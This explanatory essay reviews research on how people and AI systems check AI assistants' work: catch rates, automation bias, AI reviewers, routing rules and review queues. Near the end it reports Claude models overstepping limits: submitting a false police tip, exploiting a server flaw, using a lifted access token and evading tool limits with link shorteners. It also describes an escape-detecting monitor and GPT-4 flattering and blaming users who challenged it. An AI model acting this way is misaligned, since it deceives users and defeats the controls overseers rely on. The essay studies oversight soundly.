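A lower catch rate also weakens the case for checking. In the earlier office example, a check takes 15 minutes and a repair takes 40. With an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 70%, checking is worthwhile if a missed error would lose more than about 36 hours of work. At a catch rate of 40%, the threshold rises to about 63 hours. It may therefore be reasonable for some people to stop checking a very good assistant, but they should make that choice deliberately.

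The 40% figure is only an illustration. The students judged one image after another, whereas a contract reviewer can slow down and reread. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks, so it is unclear how far catch rates fall over months of ordinary work.

### Expertise and its loss

Knowledge of the subject helps reviewers catch errors. In the programming experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners fixed fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

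Radiologists show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a newer randomised simulation with 20 residents, found that a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by roughly 90%, but the small sample makes the size of the effect very uncertain.

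People who delegate work to AI may gradually lose the knowledge they need to review it. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. He also quotes an Anthropic employee who worried less about losing the ability to do the work than the ability to supervise AI safely. These are anecdotes, and a crew with minutes to react differs from someone reading a report. But a person who learns a job entirely by approving an assistant's work may never acquire that knowledge.

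### Fatigue, time pressure and skipped checks

Checking someone else's work can be more tiring than doing the work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the workload of programmers trying to understand code, regardless of their experience or the code's length. The paper attributes this to programmers having to both understand the code and compare the AI's account with their own understanding. A developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described having to read results "line by line" because they were accountable for them.

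Hallsworth also discusses a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 workers, in which people who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Workers who could confidently hand over repetitive tasks felt better. These results are consistent with checking being the tiring part of working with AI, but people with demanding jobs may also do more oversight. None of these studies shows how many more errors reviewers miss when they are tired.

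People under time pressure skip checks to finish sooner. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people said they checked less when they were rushed, when little depended on the result, or when the assistant had been right before. Incentives also matter. Axios reports that, according to a March 2026 paper, service workers failed to check AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

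Surveys suggest that many workers check only some of the time.

- Developers: 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verify it before adding it to a project. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Fatigue and the Verification Gap*, takes the figures from a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells software for checking code.
- Workers in general: 40% review AI output every time, 25% most of the time and 17% only when something seems off, while 18% trust it as it is, according to Allwork.Space's *One in three workers skip reviewing AI output, putting accuracy at risk* (2026).
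- US workers who use AI: they used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked only 5%, according to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed adults.

These figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look. A developer who doesn't verify a throwaway script may be using time sensibly, and an output may go unedited because someone checked it thoroughly and found it correct. But people may claim to check more than they do, and the programming experiment shows that a check can test nothing relevant.

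### Challenging the assistant

A reviewer who suspects an error will often ask the assistant about it. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied 72 BCG employees who did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend for investment. Walsh explains in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and found a pattern of escalation. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. When questioned further, it apologized, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, its replies used a wider range of arguments and appeals. Sometimes GPT-4 blamed the user for the confusion, for example for not supplying financial data.

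The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because if the recommendation was defensible, there was nothing wrong with defending it, and the consultants didn't necessarily miss an error when they accepted it. The model's age also makes the study poor evidence about how assistants respond to challenges in December 2026.

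Assistants can also give in too easily. Axios describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot tells the user they're exactly right, then makes another mistake. So neither a firm defence nor a quick apology is good evidence about the original answer. A user can test this by challenging ten answers known to be right and ten known to be wrong. If the assistant changes its answer about equally often in both groups, its response to a challenge is almost useless for judging whether an answer is right. Whatever the result, the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat still applies.

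### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested few of the usual remedies on people who review the work of AI assistants, and none of the tests cited here used the strongest models of December 2026. The age of the model matters less when researchers plant the errors themselves, because the test then measures the reviewer's performance.

| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from |
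|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | Doctors using AI models, with mixed results |
| Forced pauses | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions |
| Planted errors with feedback | Medical images and baggage screening; one indirect result with a coding agent |
| Rotation | Research on monitoring and baggage screening |
| Practice without the assistant | Aviation |

A reviewer who forms a judgement before seeing the output has something to compare it with. All the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues did this, and they still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether judging first helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors used AI for either a first opinion or a second one. Both groups did better than doctors with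 conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI didn't do clearly better than the AI alone. The evidence for judging first is therefore modest, and forming a full judgement takes nearly as long as doing the job. A quicker option is to write down one thing the output should contain. Before opening the spreadsheet, the retailer in the earlier example could have noted that there were 1,000 orders.

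Forced pauses are a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a problem before or while they receive AI advice. Dissanayake and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 and 2025 in which such measures reduced reliance on wrong advice. In their own experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding a defect creates extra work, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that more time leads to better checks. A pause with a question attached, such as "which requirement has no test?", seems more promising than a pause alone, which wouldn't have turned the 23 generic checks into relevant ones.

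That idea may also disappoint. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. The speed is useful, but the added confidence could be a problem for reviewers who are already overconfident.

There is better evidence for planting known errors in the work and telling reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on 290 people who label medical images for prize money. One image in three had a known answer, and people got feedback on those images only. Among the other images, 20% of the cells were always cancerous. When the share was also 20% in the feedback images, people missed roughly 35–40% of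 the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When the share in the feedback images was half, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much time a missed error wastes. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors, and planted errors raise the catch rate from 40% to 70% but also raise false alarms from 5% to 10% of the correct outputs. The reviewer finds six more errors but also investigates 49 more correct outputs, which takes about 33 hours at 40 minutes each. If each missed error wastes 300 minutes, finding the six errors saves only 26 hours after subtracting the time spent investigating them. If each wastes 3,000 minutes, finding them saves almost 300 hours.

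Epping and colleagues also found a way to reduce misses without many false alarms. They asked some people to estimate how likely each cell was to be cancerous, instead of answering yes or no, and combined nine people's estimates. They then used the images with known answers to correct both the individual and combined estimates. With the 20% feedback, this method missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for a majority vote on yes/no answers, and raised false alarms on only about 3% of healthy cells. The method needs several reviewers per item and a stock of items with known answers, so it suits large volumes of short, similar items.

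The closest thing to a test with an AI agent is the rise from 28% to 51% in the programming experiment, after participants saw their first results. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, so feedback may improve people's checks without making them better judges of their own work. An office that plants errors also has to remove them all before anyone uses the output.

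Rotating reviewers is reasonable, because people get worse at detecting problems during long periods of monitoring, and airports move baggage screeners between tasks. Hallsworth proposes similar measures for AI, including a limit on how many systems one person supervises and some working time without oversight duties. Nobody seems to have tested whether these measures help reviewers catch a larger share of errors. Rotation also works poorly for a long software project or legal case, because each new reviewer would first have to learn the background.

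Training in how AI works is more popular than the evidence justifies. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did much worse when given wrong advice, although the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped somewhat. The Conversation's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that employees with AI training make fewer errors, but careful employees may also be more likely to take the training. Python skill predicted who found the defects and experience with agents did not, so an organisation with a limited budget should probably spend more of it on subject knowledge than on AI training.

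Practice without the assistant, which Hallsworth also recommends, could maintain that knowledge. It is untested as a way to catch more errors in AI output, but it need not take much time. In the office example with a 5% error rate and a loss of 300 minutes, doing a job by hand takes about 34 minutes longer than delegating and checking it. A worker who did one job in 20 by hand would add less than two minutes to the average job. If the assistant did the same job separately, the worker could compare the two versions and see which mistakes each had made.

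## Using AI to help check AI

Good reviewers are scarce and get tired, so it is tempting to give AI some of the checking too. There are four common arrangements:

- Self-checking: the assistant rechecks its own work.
- AI review: a second model reads the work and accepts or rejects it.
- Assisted review: a person decides, with help from a model.
- Routing: a rule chooses between a person's answer and a model's, case by case.

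All four depend on the checker making different mistakes from the author. Suppose an assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a checker doing the same work would make 100. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the checker would also get about five of the assistant's 50 wrong, leaving about 45 it could catch. But if all 50 are among the checker's 100, it may catch none. The checker is 90% accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how many errors it will find.

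The example is a little too pessimistic, because a checker can sometimes recognise an error in work it couldn't have done itself, as people did with the highlighted routes through the largest mazes.

### How far the errors of people and models overlap

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks resembled those involved in overseeing AI, such as checking facts, judging whether an agent's plan was safe and spotting deception. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers. Three people answered each question without help, three others with one kind of AI help, and three more with a second kind. The most common answer in each group counted as the human answer.

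People without help got 62.5% of the questions right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect chooser, which always picked a right answer when either side had one, would fail only on the 22.0% that both got wrong. It would score 78.0%, almost 13 percentage points more than Sonnet alone.

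The gain would be larger if the errors overlapped less. People were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 34.7%, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 13.0%. Overlap is usually measured by the correlation φ = (*b* − *pq*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)), where *p* and *q* are the two error rates and *b* is the share of questions that both get wrong. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both get exactly the same questions wrong. For the figures in the table, φ is 0.39.

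On questions set aside for testing, Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Always choosing the better of the two models' answers would have scored 74.9% on those questions, compared with 78.1–79.1% for always choosing the better of a person's and one model's. A person's judgement therefore added more than a second model's, although it costs far more.

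These figures don't describe ordinary office work. The researchers wanted tasks on which both sides make mistakes, so they left out datasets where a screening model scored 70% or more. They also accepted datasets in which up to 10% of the reference answers were wrong. When two sources correctly answer a question whose reference answer is wrong, they appear to share an error, so the true correlations may be lower.

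A second model can also add nothing. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, and no other agent solved the one it missed. Even a perfect method of choosing among the five agents' answers would therefore have scored 98%, the same as Astra alone. A weaker agent might still have noticed a flaw in Astra's reasoning, but its own answers could not have corrected any of Astra's.

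### When an assistant rechecks itself

A common form of self-checking is to run the same task several times and look for disagreement. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this can't reveal an error the model makes every time.

The physics test contains an example of each case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the problems once with web access and once without. On one problem, it took starting data from a related paper instead of the request only when it had web access, so comparing the two runs could have exposed the mistake. On another, it reached the same wrong conclusion about an infinite series in both runs, so comparing them would have made that conclusion seem more reliable.

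Liu and colleagues also cite research in which models often made their reasoning worse when they tried to correct it without outside feedback. Those studies are mostly from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. In Ahuja's 2026 tests on financial documents, self-checking more than doubled the response time without detectably improving accuracy.

But assistants do catch their own mistakes, particularly when new information arrives. For more than 50 hours across three experiments at a US X-ray facility, one scientist directed a team of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code. A lead agent coordinated others that ran the instrument, analysed the data or chose where to measure next. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues kept all the messages and traced who introduced, caught and fixed each error (*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, 2026).

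The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors, depending on the experiment, and it caught its own error in 16–29% of all corrections. The researchers suggest that later messages or events may have prompted an agent to revisit what it had said. A single participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in only 7–13% of corrections, while 59–68% involved at least two participants.

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but caught many of the other participants' errors. These catches made up 18% of all corrections in two of the experiments, close to the lead agent's 18% and 22%. In the other experiment, the scientist's share was 8% and the lead agent's was 25%.

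The scientist and the agents tended to notice different things. In one case, the lead agent checked the setting for the minimum distance between measurements and confirmed that it was 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then fixed the code. The agents also caught the scientist's slips, such as the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

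One scientist's work is a very small sample, and an AI model did most of the labelling. People reviewed a sample of the reconstructed chains of events and confirmed 62–86% of those. The record also covers only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't show what share of all errors the scientist or the agents caught.

### A second model as reviewer

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite of one worry about AI reviewers, which is that they will believe an assistant that claims to have checked everything. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price, good food and good service. Half the recommendations failed one criterion, and in each of those cases the reviewer could see a customer's comment that revealed the problem.

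The researchers varied only the labels on the evidence and how much the assistant appeared to have checked. Some recommendations came alone, while others came with a short summary of the assistant's steps, a detailed walk-through of each criterion, or a walk-through in which the assistant also claimed to have double-checked the criterion in question. Across 4,551 judgements, the reviewers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, whatever account came with them. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

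A reviewer like that saves almost no work. The table shows the effect of several false-alarm rates when a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs and catches all 50 errors in them.

| Correct outputs rejected | Outputs a person must then read | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 58% | 601 | 8% |
| 96% | 962 | 5% |

The effect occurred mainly in three open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run). Results for the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed. Part of the problem was that some versions of the task didn't show which restaurant each comment described. In those versions, the models gave this as a reason in about 60% of false alarms. Labelling each comment with its restaurant cut false alarms sharply, though some models still rejected more correct work when the accounts were longer.

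It is sensible to give an AI reviewer the original request, the output and clearly labelled evidence, but not the assistant's account of how carefully it worked. The study can't show whether a long account would help hide an error when evidence of the error is missing. That case is probably more dangerous, since a silent defect rarely comes with a comment that reveals it.

An AI code reviewer needs the original request for the same reason. In the earlier refund example, the function was consistent with its four tests, but neither the code nor the tests specified that the £500 limit applied to the total refunded on an order. A model that saw only the code and tests would have had to guess the rule.

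A team can test its AI code reviewer on past changes that it already knows to be sound or defective. Suppose it collects 40 defective changes and 160 sound ones, and the reviewer flags 30 of the defective ones and 16 of the sound ones. The reviewer's catch rate is 75%, its false-alarm rate is 10%, and 65% of the changes it flags are defective. But if only 5% of changes in daily work are defective, that last figure falls to about 28%, and programmers who find nothing wrong with most flagged changes may start to ignore the flags. Recent private changes make the best test, because the model may have been trained on fixes to older public code.

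A supplier that advertises only a catch rate has left out half the result.

### Help that brings people closer to the model's mistakes

In assisted review, the person still makes the decision, which sounds safer than leaving it to a model. Shi and colleagues tested one arrangement in which Sonnet suggested up to three answers, with a short reason for each. The suggestions appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in them, so that people wouldn't simply choose the one it rated highest.

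| | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Score of a perfect chooser between people and Sonnet | 78.0% | about 72% |

Overall accuracy barely changed. People became more accurate on questions where Sonnet didn't need correcting, but they corrected far fewer of its errors. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong and another was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one on a dataset about deception, and 16% did on one about values in conversation.

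In the other arrangement, Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A manager who measured only overall accuracy would have called the arrangement a success. People were supposed to answer the uncertain parts, but on one dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and most people had nothing left to answer.

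The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so something other than the help could explain part of the change. "Wrong" also refers to the answers the models gave when working alone, not to the suggestions people saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people. The results also varied a lot by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on a dataset of factual questions. The fall in useful corrections still looks real, because it appeared with both methods and resembles the automation bias of doctors who receive wrong advice.

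Showing people evidence without a verdict may help them more. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. Similarly, in the experiment on wildlife articles, people given three relevant paragraphs rejected about twice as many wrong answers as people given an AI explanation.

An automated check can also weaken a person's review even if it offers no suggestions. Fahn and Li argue that people check work less carefully once they believe a system has checked it, because careful checking then seems less worthwhile. They mention evidence from algorithm-assisted evaluation but don't name a study, so their claim is better treated as a plausible argument than as a measured effect.

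Whether an automated check reduces the number of errors that escape depends on how much the person's catch rate drops. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors and a person alone catches 70%, so 15 escape. An automated check that catches 60% of the errors leaves 20. If the person still catches 70% of those, only six escape. If the person's catch rate drops to 25%, 15 escape, the same number as without the automated check, although the person has less work.

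Some drop is likely even if the person tries just as hard, because the errors a model misses also tend to be hard for people to catch. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working without help were right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right, but on only 37% of those it got wrong.

Checking less can also be the right decision. In the office example, where a human check takes 15 minutes, a repair takes 40 and the catch rate is 70%, a human check is worthwhile if a missed error would lose the office more than 40 + 15/(0.7 × the error rate) minutes. An automated check that cuts the error rate from 5% to 2% therefore raises the threshold from 469 minutes to about 1,100. An office could test whether people are relaxing too much by hiding the automated result from them on a random sample of outputs and comparing their catch rates with and without it.

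### Why routing rules gained nothing

A routing rule is meant to approximate the perfect chooser without knowing the right answers. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds. The first adjusted the person's and the model's confidence scores to match past accuracy, then took the answer with the higher score. The second used the person's answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used both confidence scores to predict how likely the person and the model each were to be right.

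The study tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination picked after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points lower than the score from the better of the two sources alone.

The earlier table of right and wrong answers shows why it is hard to do better. The choice matters only on the 28.2% of questions where exactly one of the two answers is right. Always using Sonnet gives the right answer on 55% of these questions and scores 65.3% overall. Choosing at random would score 63.9% overall. A rule that chose correctly on 65% of these questions would score only 68.1% overall, ten points below the perfect chooser.

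The confidence scores weren't good enough to reliably get even that far. Discrimination was 0.73 for Sonnet's scores, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for the level of agreement among the three people. Adjusting the scores improved calibration but not necessarily discrimination.

Sorting questions by the kind of task may work better than sorting them by confidence. People corrected relatively many of the models' errors on questions about deception, but the models were much stronger than people on questions about bias. When the researchers routed questions by content, they captured more of the useful human corrections than with one confidence measure, but they also replaced more of the model's right answers. An office with a record of past corrections could test a simpler rule, such as sending all credit notes to a person, and keep it only if it does better than always using whichever is stronger,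 the person or the model.

### When the person is the weaker judge

Human review is usually the last safeguard, but on some tasks people are now much less accurate than the system they are checking. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October. The system works through a simulated case step by step, asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis.

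EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The doctors' disadvantage is partly due to the test. When Microsoft reported an earlier version in 2025, *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the 21 generalists couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. In the new study, access to textbooks closed less than a quarter of the gap on the hard cases. The study still compares the system with individual doctors instead of specialist teams, and it can't show whether patients would do better.

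Some such results also involve real cases, not just simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on an April study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on tasks that included real emergency department cases.

Both studies compare doctors with AI, but neither shows what happens when a doctor reviews an AI diagnosis. The emergency scores still allow a rough estimate of the harm such a review could do. If the doctor's errors and the system's are unrelated, and the two never give the same wrong diagnosis, they would disagree in about 62 of 100 cases. The system would be right in about 42 of those, the doctor in about nine, and neither in the rest. A doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would correct about nine wrong diagnoses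 but replace about 42 right ones with wrong ones.

Overriding a model raises accuracy only if the person is right more often than the model in the cases they override, which is possible even if the person is less accurate overall. Replacing Sonnet's answer with the human's on every question in the study by Shi and colleagues would have corrected 12.7% of all answers and spoiled 15.5%, a net loss of almost three percentage points. A person who overrode Sonnet only on a well-chosen third of those disagreements could have improved the result a good deal. Choosing those cases is difficult in practice. In the skin-disease study, doctors kept a wrong answer against correct advice about twice as often as they kept a correct answer against wrong advice.

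Experts can also mistake a correct answer for an error. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had failed several more of the physics problems, but when they went back to the physicists who had supplied them, they found subtle mistakes in the physicists' own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every one of these cases. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. When experts re-examined six physics benchmarks, 63% of the apparent errors they audited were due to faulty questions or answer keys.

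We should expect this when a model becomes more accurate than its answer key. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time, the key is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the model is right about 71% of the time. If the key were right 99.5% of the time, the model would be right in only about 20% of disagreements. The physicists' corrections are also limited because they began with disagreements, so if Astra and a physicist had made the same mistake, the answer would still count as correct.

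A reviewer who disagrees with a strong assistant should recheck both answers rather than simply replace the assistant's. To override it, the reviewer should have a specific reason, such as a fact the assistant didn't have, a source it misread or a test its answer fails. If the assistant has a much better record than the reviewer, overriding it on a feeling alone will probably make things worse.

A person can provide such evidence without being better than the AI at the whole task. A doctor can examine the patient again, and an accountant can call a supplier. A reviewer could also have spotted some mistakes in the physics test without redoing the calculation. Two of the weaker agents used formulas for five dimensions on a four-dimensional problem, and Opus 5.5's borrowed starting data contradicted the data in the request. Reviewers can catch errors like these by comparing the assistant's inputs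 with the request, even in work they couldn't have done.

People also still decide what the work is for. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question worth asking and turned it into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems tend to dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, though Chandra and colleagues say others may have had different experiences.

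Liu and colleagues give another reason to keep a person involved, which would apply even if AI could check its own work perfectly. In high-stakes work, someone has to understand the result and accept responsibility for using it. A person can do this without often overruling the assistant. For example, a doctor can be responsible for a treatment while accepting nearly all of a system's diagnoses, provided the doctor knows how accurate the system is on similar patients and has the time and authority to order another test when something doesn't fit.

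## Organising review in a team or institution

Reviewers need time and authority, and only the organisation can provide them. Time is usually scarcer. Suppose a team's AI assistants produce 400 outputs a week and each takes 15 minutes to check, so checking them all would take 100 hours. If the team has only 40 hours, it could spend six minutes on each output, which is probably too little to find anything subtle. Or it could spend 30 minutes on each of the 40 outputs with the highest stakes (20 hours) and 15 minutes on each of 72 chosen at random from the other 360 (18 hours), for a total of 38 hours.

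This plan leaves 288 outputs unread every week. If 5% of the routine outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors in what they read, they will find only two or three of the 18 errors. A team that can't accept this has to change something other than how its reviewers read, because most of the errors are in the unread outputs.

### When output grows and review time does not

If the team instead spends 15 minutes on every output, it can read 160 a week and the queue grows by 240. After ten weeks, 2,400 outputs are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 weeks.

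Delays also build up when the team has just enough time for its reviews. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles items that arrive at random and vary a lot in how long they take to review. The average wait is *s* × ρ/(1 − ρ), where *s* is the average time to review an item and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing. The 38-hour plan takes 95% of one full-time reviewer's week, so an output waits more than six hours on average before anyone opens it. At 80%, the wait is about an hour and a half. The team could get down to 80% by sampling 48 routine outputs instead of 72.

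Programmers ran into this problem early. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more code changes, while review times rose by 91%. Those teams may have differed in other ways, but one would expect both figures to rise like this if code arrived faster and the number of reviewers stayed the same.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. In early November 2026, its public list for the 2027 meeting had 1,665 papers. That is about 17 for each of the 99 committee members, whereas 800 papers would have been about eight each. STOC reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

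Reviewers seldom let a queue grow forever, and the easiest way to clear it is to approve work without reading it. The records will still show that a person approved everything. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe offices where someone uses an AI tool to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, then sends it to an expert for a "sanity check" that takes hours. They estimate that the person drafting a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. This rough estimate comes from conversations with people in industry. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

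### Limiting what comes in

The first design choice is therefore how much work to let through to reviewers. STOC's committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions. It also ended anonymous submission, because it held that authors should stand behind their work, and made all submissions public to discourage unfinished drafts. Making submissions public also lets reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality.

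Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. STOC's instructions allow the use of AI to help with the slides, but a listed author must give the talk and be visible in the recording. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would total almost 700 hours for 1,665 papers, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

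The video puts the extra work on the people who submit. An author who understands the paper can record a plain talk in an afternoon, but one who doesn't has to learn the material first. The video tests understanding, but someone can clearly explain a proof that contains an error.

STOC calls these rules experiments, and their results aren't known yet. The 1,665 papers exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 it expected, but the count was taken before the video deadline, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules. A cap of five papers also doesn't limit growth from more people submitting one or two each.

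For 2027, ICLR limits papers that have no qualified reviewer among their authors, since these add to the reviewing work without adding anyone to do it. In 2026, it rejected a quarter of such papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Many were excellent, however, which is a good reason to limit them rather than ban them.

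An office can limit the work people send for review by hours of reviewing time, because a cap on the number of documents encourages people to send longer ones. For example, a team of ten that shares 40 hours of review can give each person four. Anyone who wants a colleague to read an 80-page report then has to decide what other work not to send.

### Making the sender check first

People who send AI output to a reviewer should check it themselves first. Suppose 20 people each send 20 outputs a week, and the 400 outputs contain 20 errors. At five minutes per output, checking takes each person 100 minutes a week. If they catch half of the errors, ten are left for the reviewers to find.

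The sender's check can become a box-ticking exercise. It works better for the sender to write a short note listing what they checked, what they compared it with and what they didn't check. A reviewer who reads "I matched all the totals to the ledger but haven't read the contract" knows where to begin. An assistant could write such a note too, so a reviewer should occasionally ask the sender to explain the work in person, which is a simpler version of STOC's video.

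### Gates that can stop an action

An organisation should put its strongest checks just before irreversible actions. Jarmak distinguishes advisory review, in which an action can go ahead even if a reviewer rejects it, from an effective gate, in which the decision controls whether the system can carry out the action.

Many offices probably have review that is only advisory without realising it. Suppose an accounts clerk correctly marks a payment "rejected" in a spreadsheet, but the bank file goes out at five o'clock with every payment in it, including the rejected one. The office can check for this problem by rejecting a harmless test payment and seeing whether it is still sent. It should also decide what happens when nobody answers in time. If an action is irreversible, it should not go ahead without an answer.

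An automated check can block an agent's action before a person reviews it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors agents during tests for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then investigate without having to react in seconds.

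### Restricting what an agent may do

Access control, the traditional approach to computer security, governs which data a user can reach. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that agents also need *action control*, which governs which inferences they may make, which tools they may use and what they may do with them.

An incident in July 2026 shows why the rules need care. Anthropic had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

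One AI assistant was instructed never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of. Listing the permitted actions instead is safer because it blocks anything the author overlooked, though it also blocks some harmless work.

Written instructions of either kind may not be enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four kinds. Claude models submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried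 the database without paying. Anthropic attributes most of these incidents to "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. It considers the real-world impact minimal.

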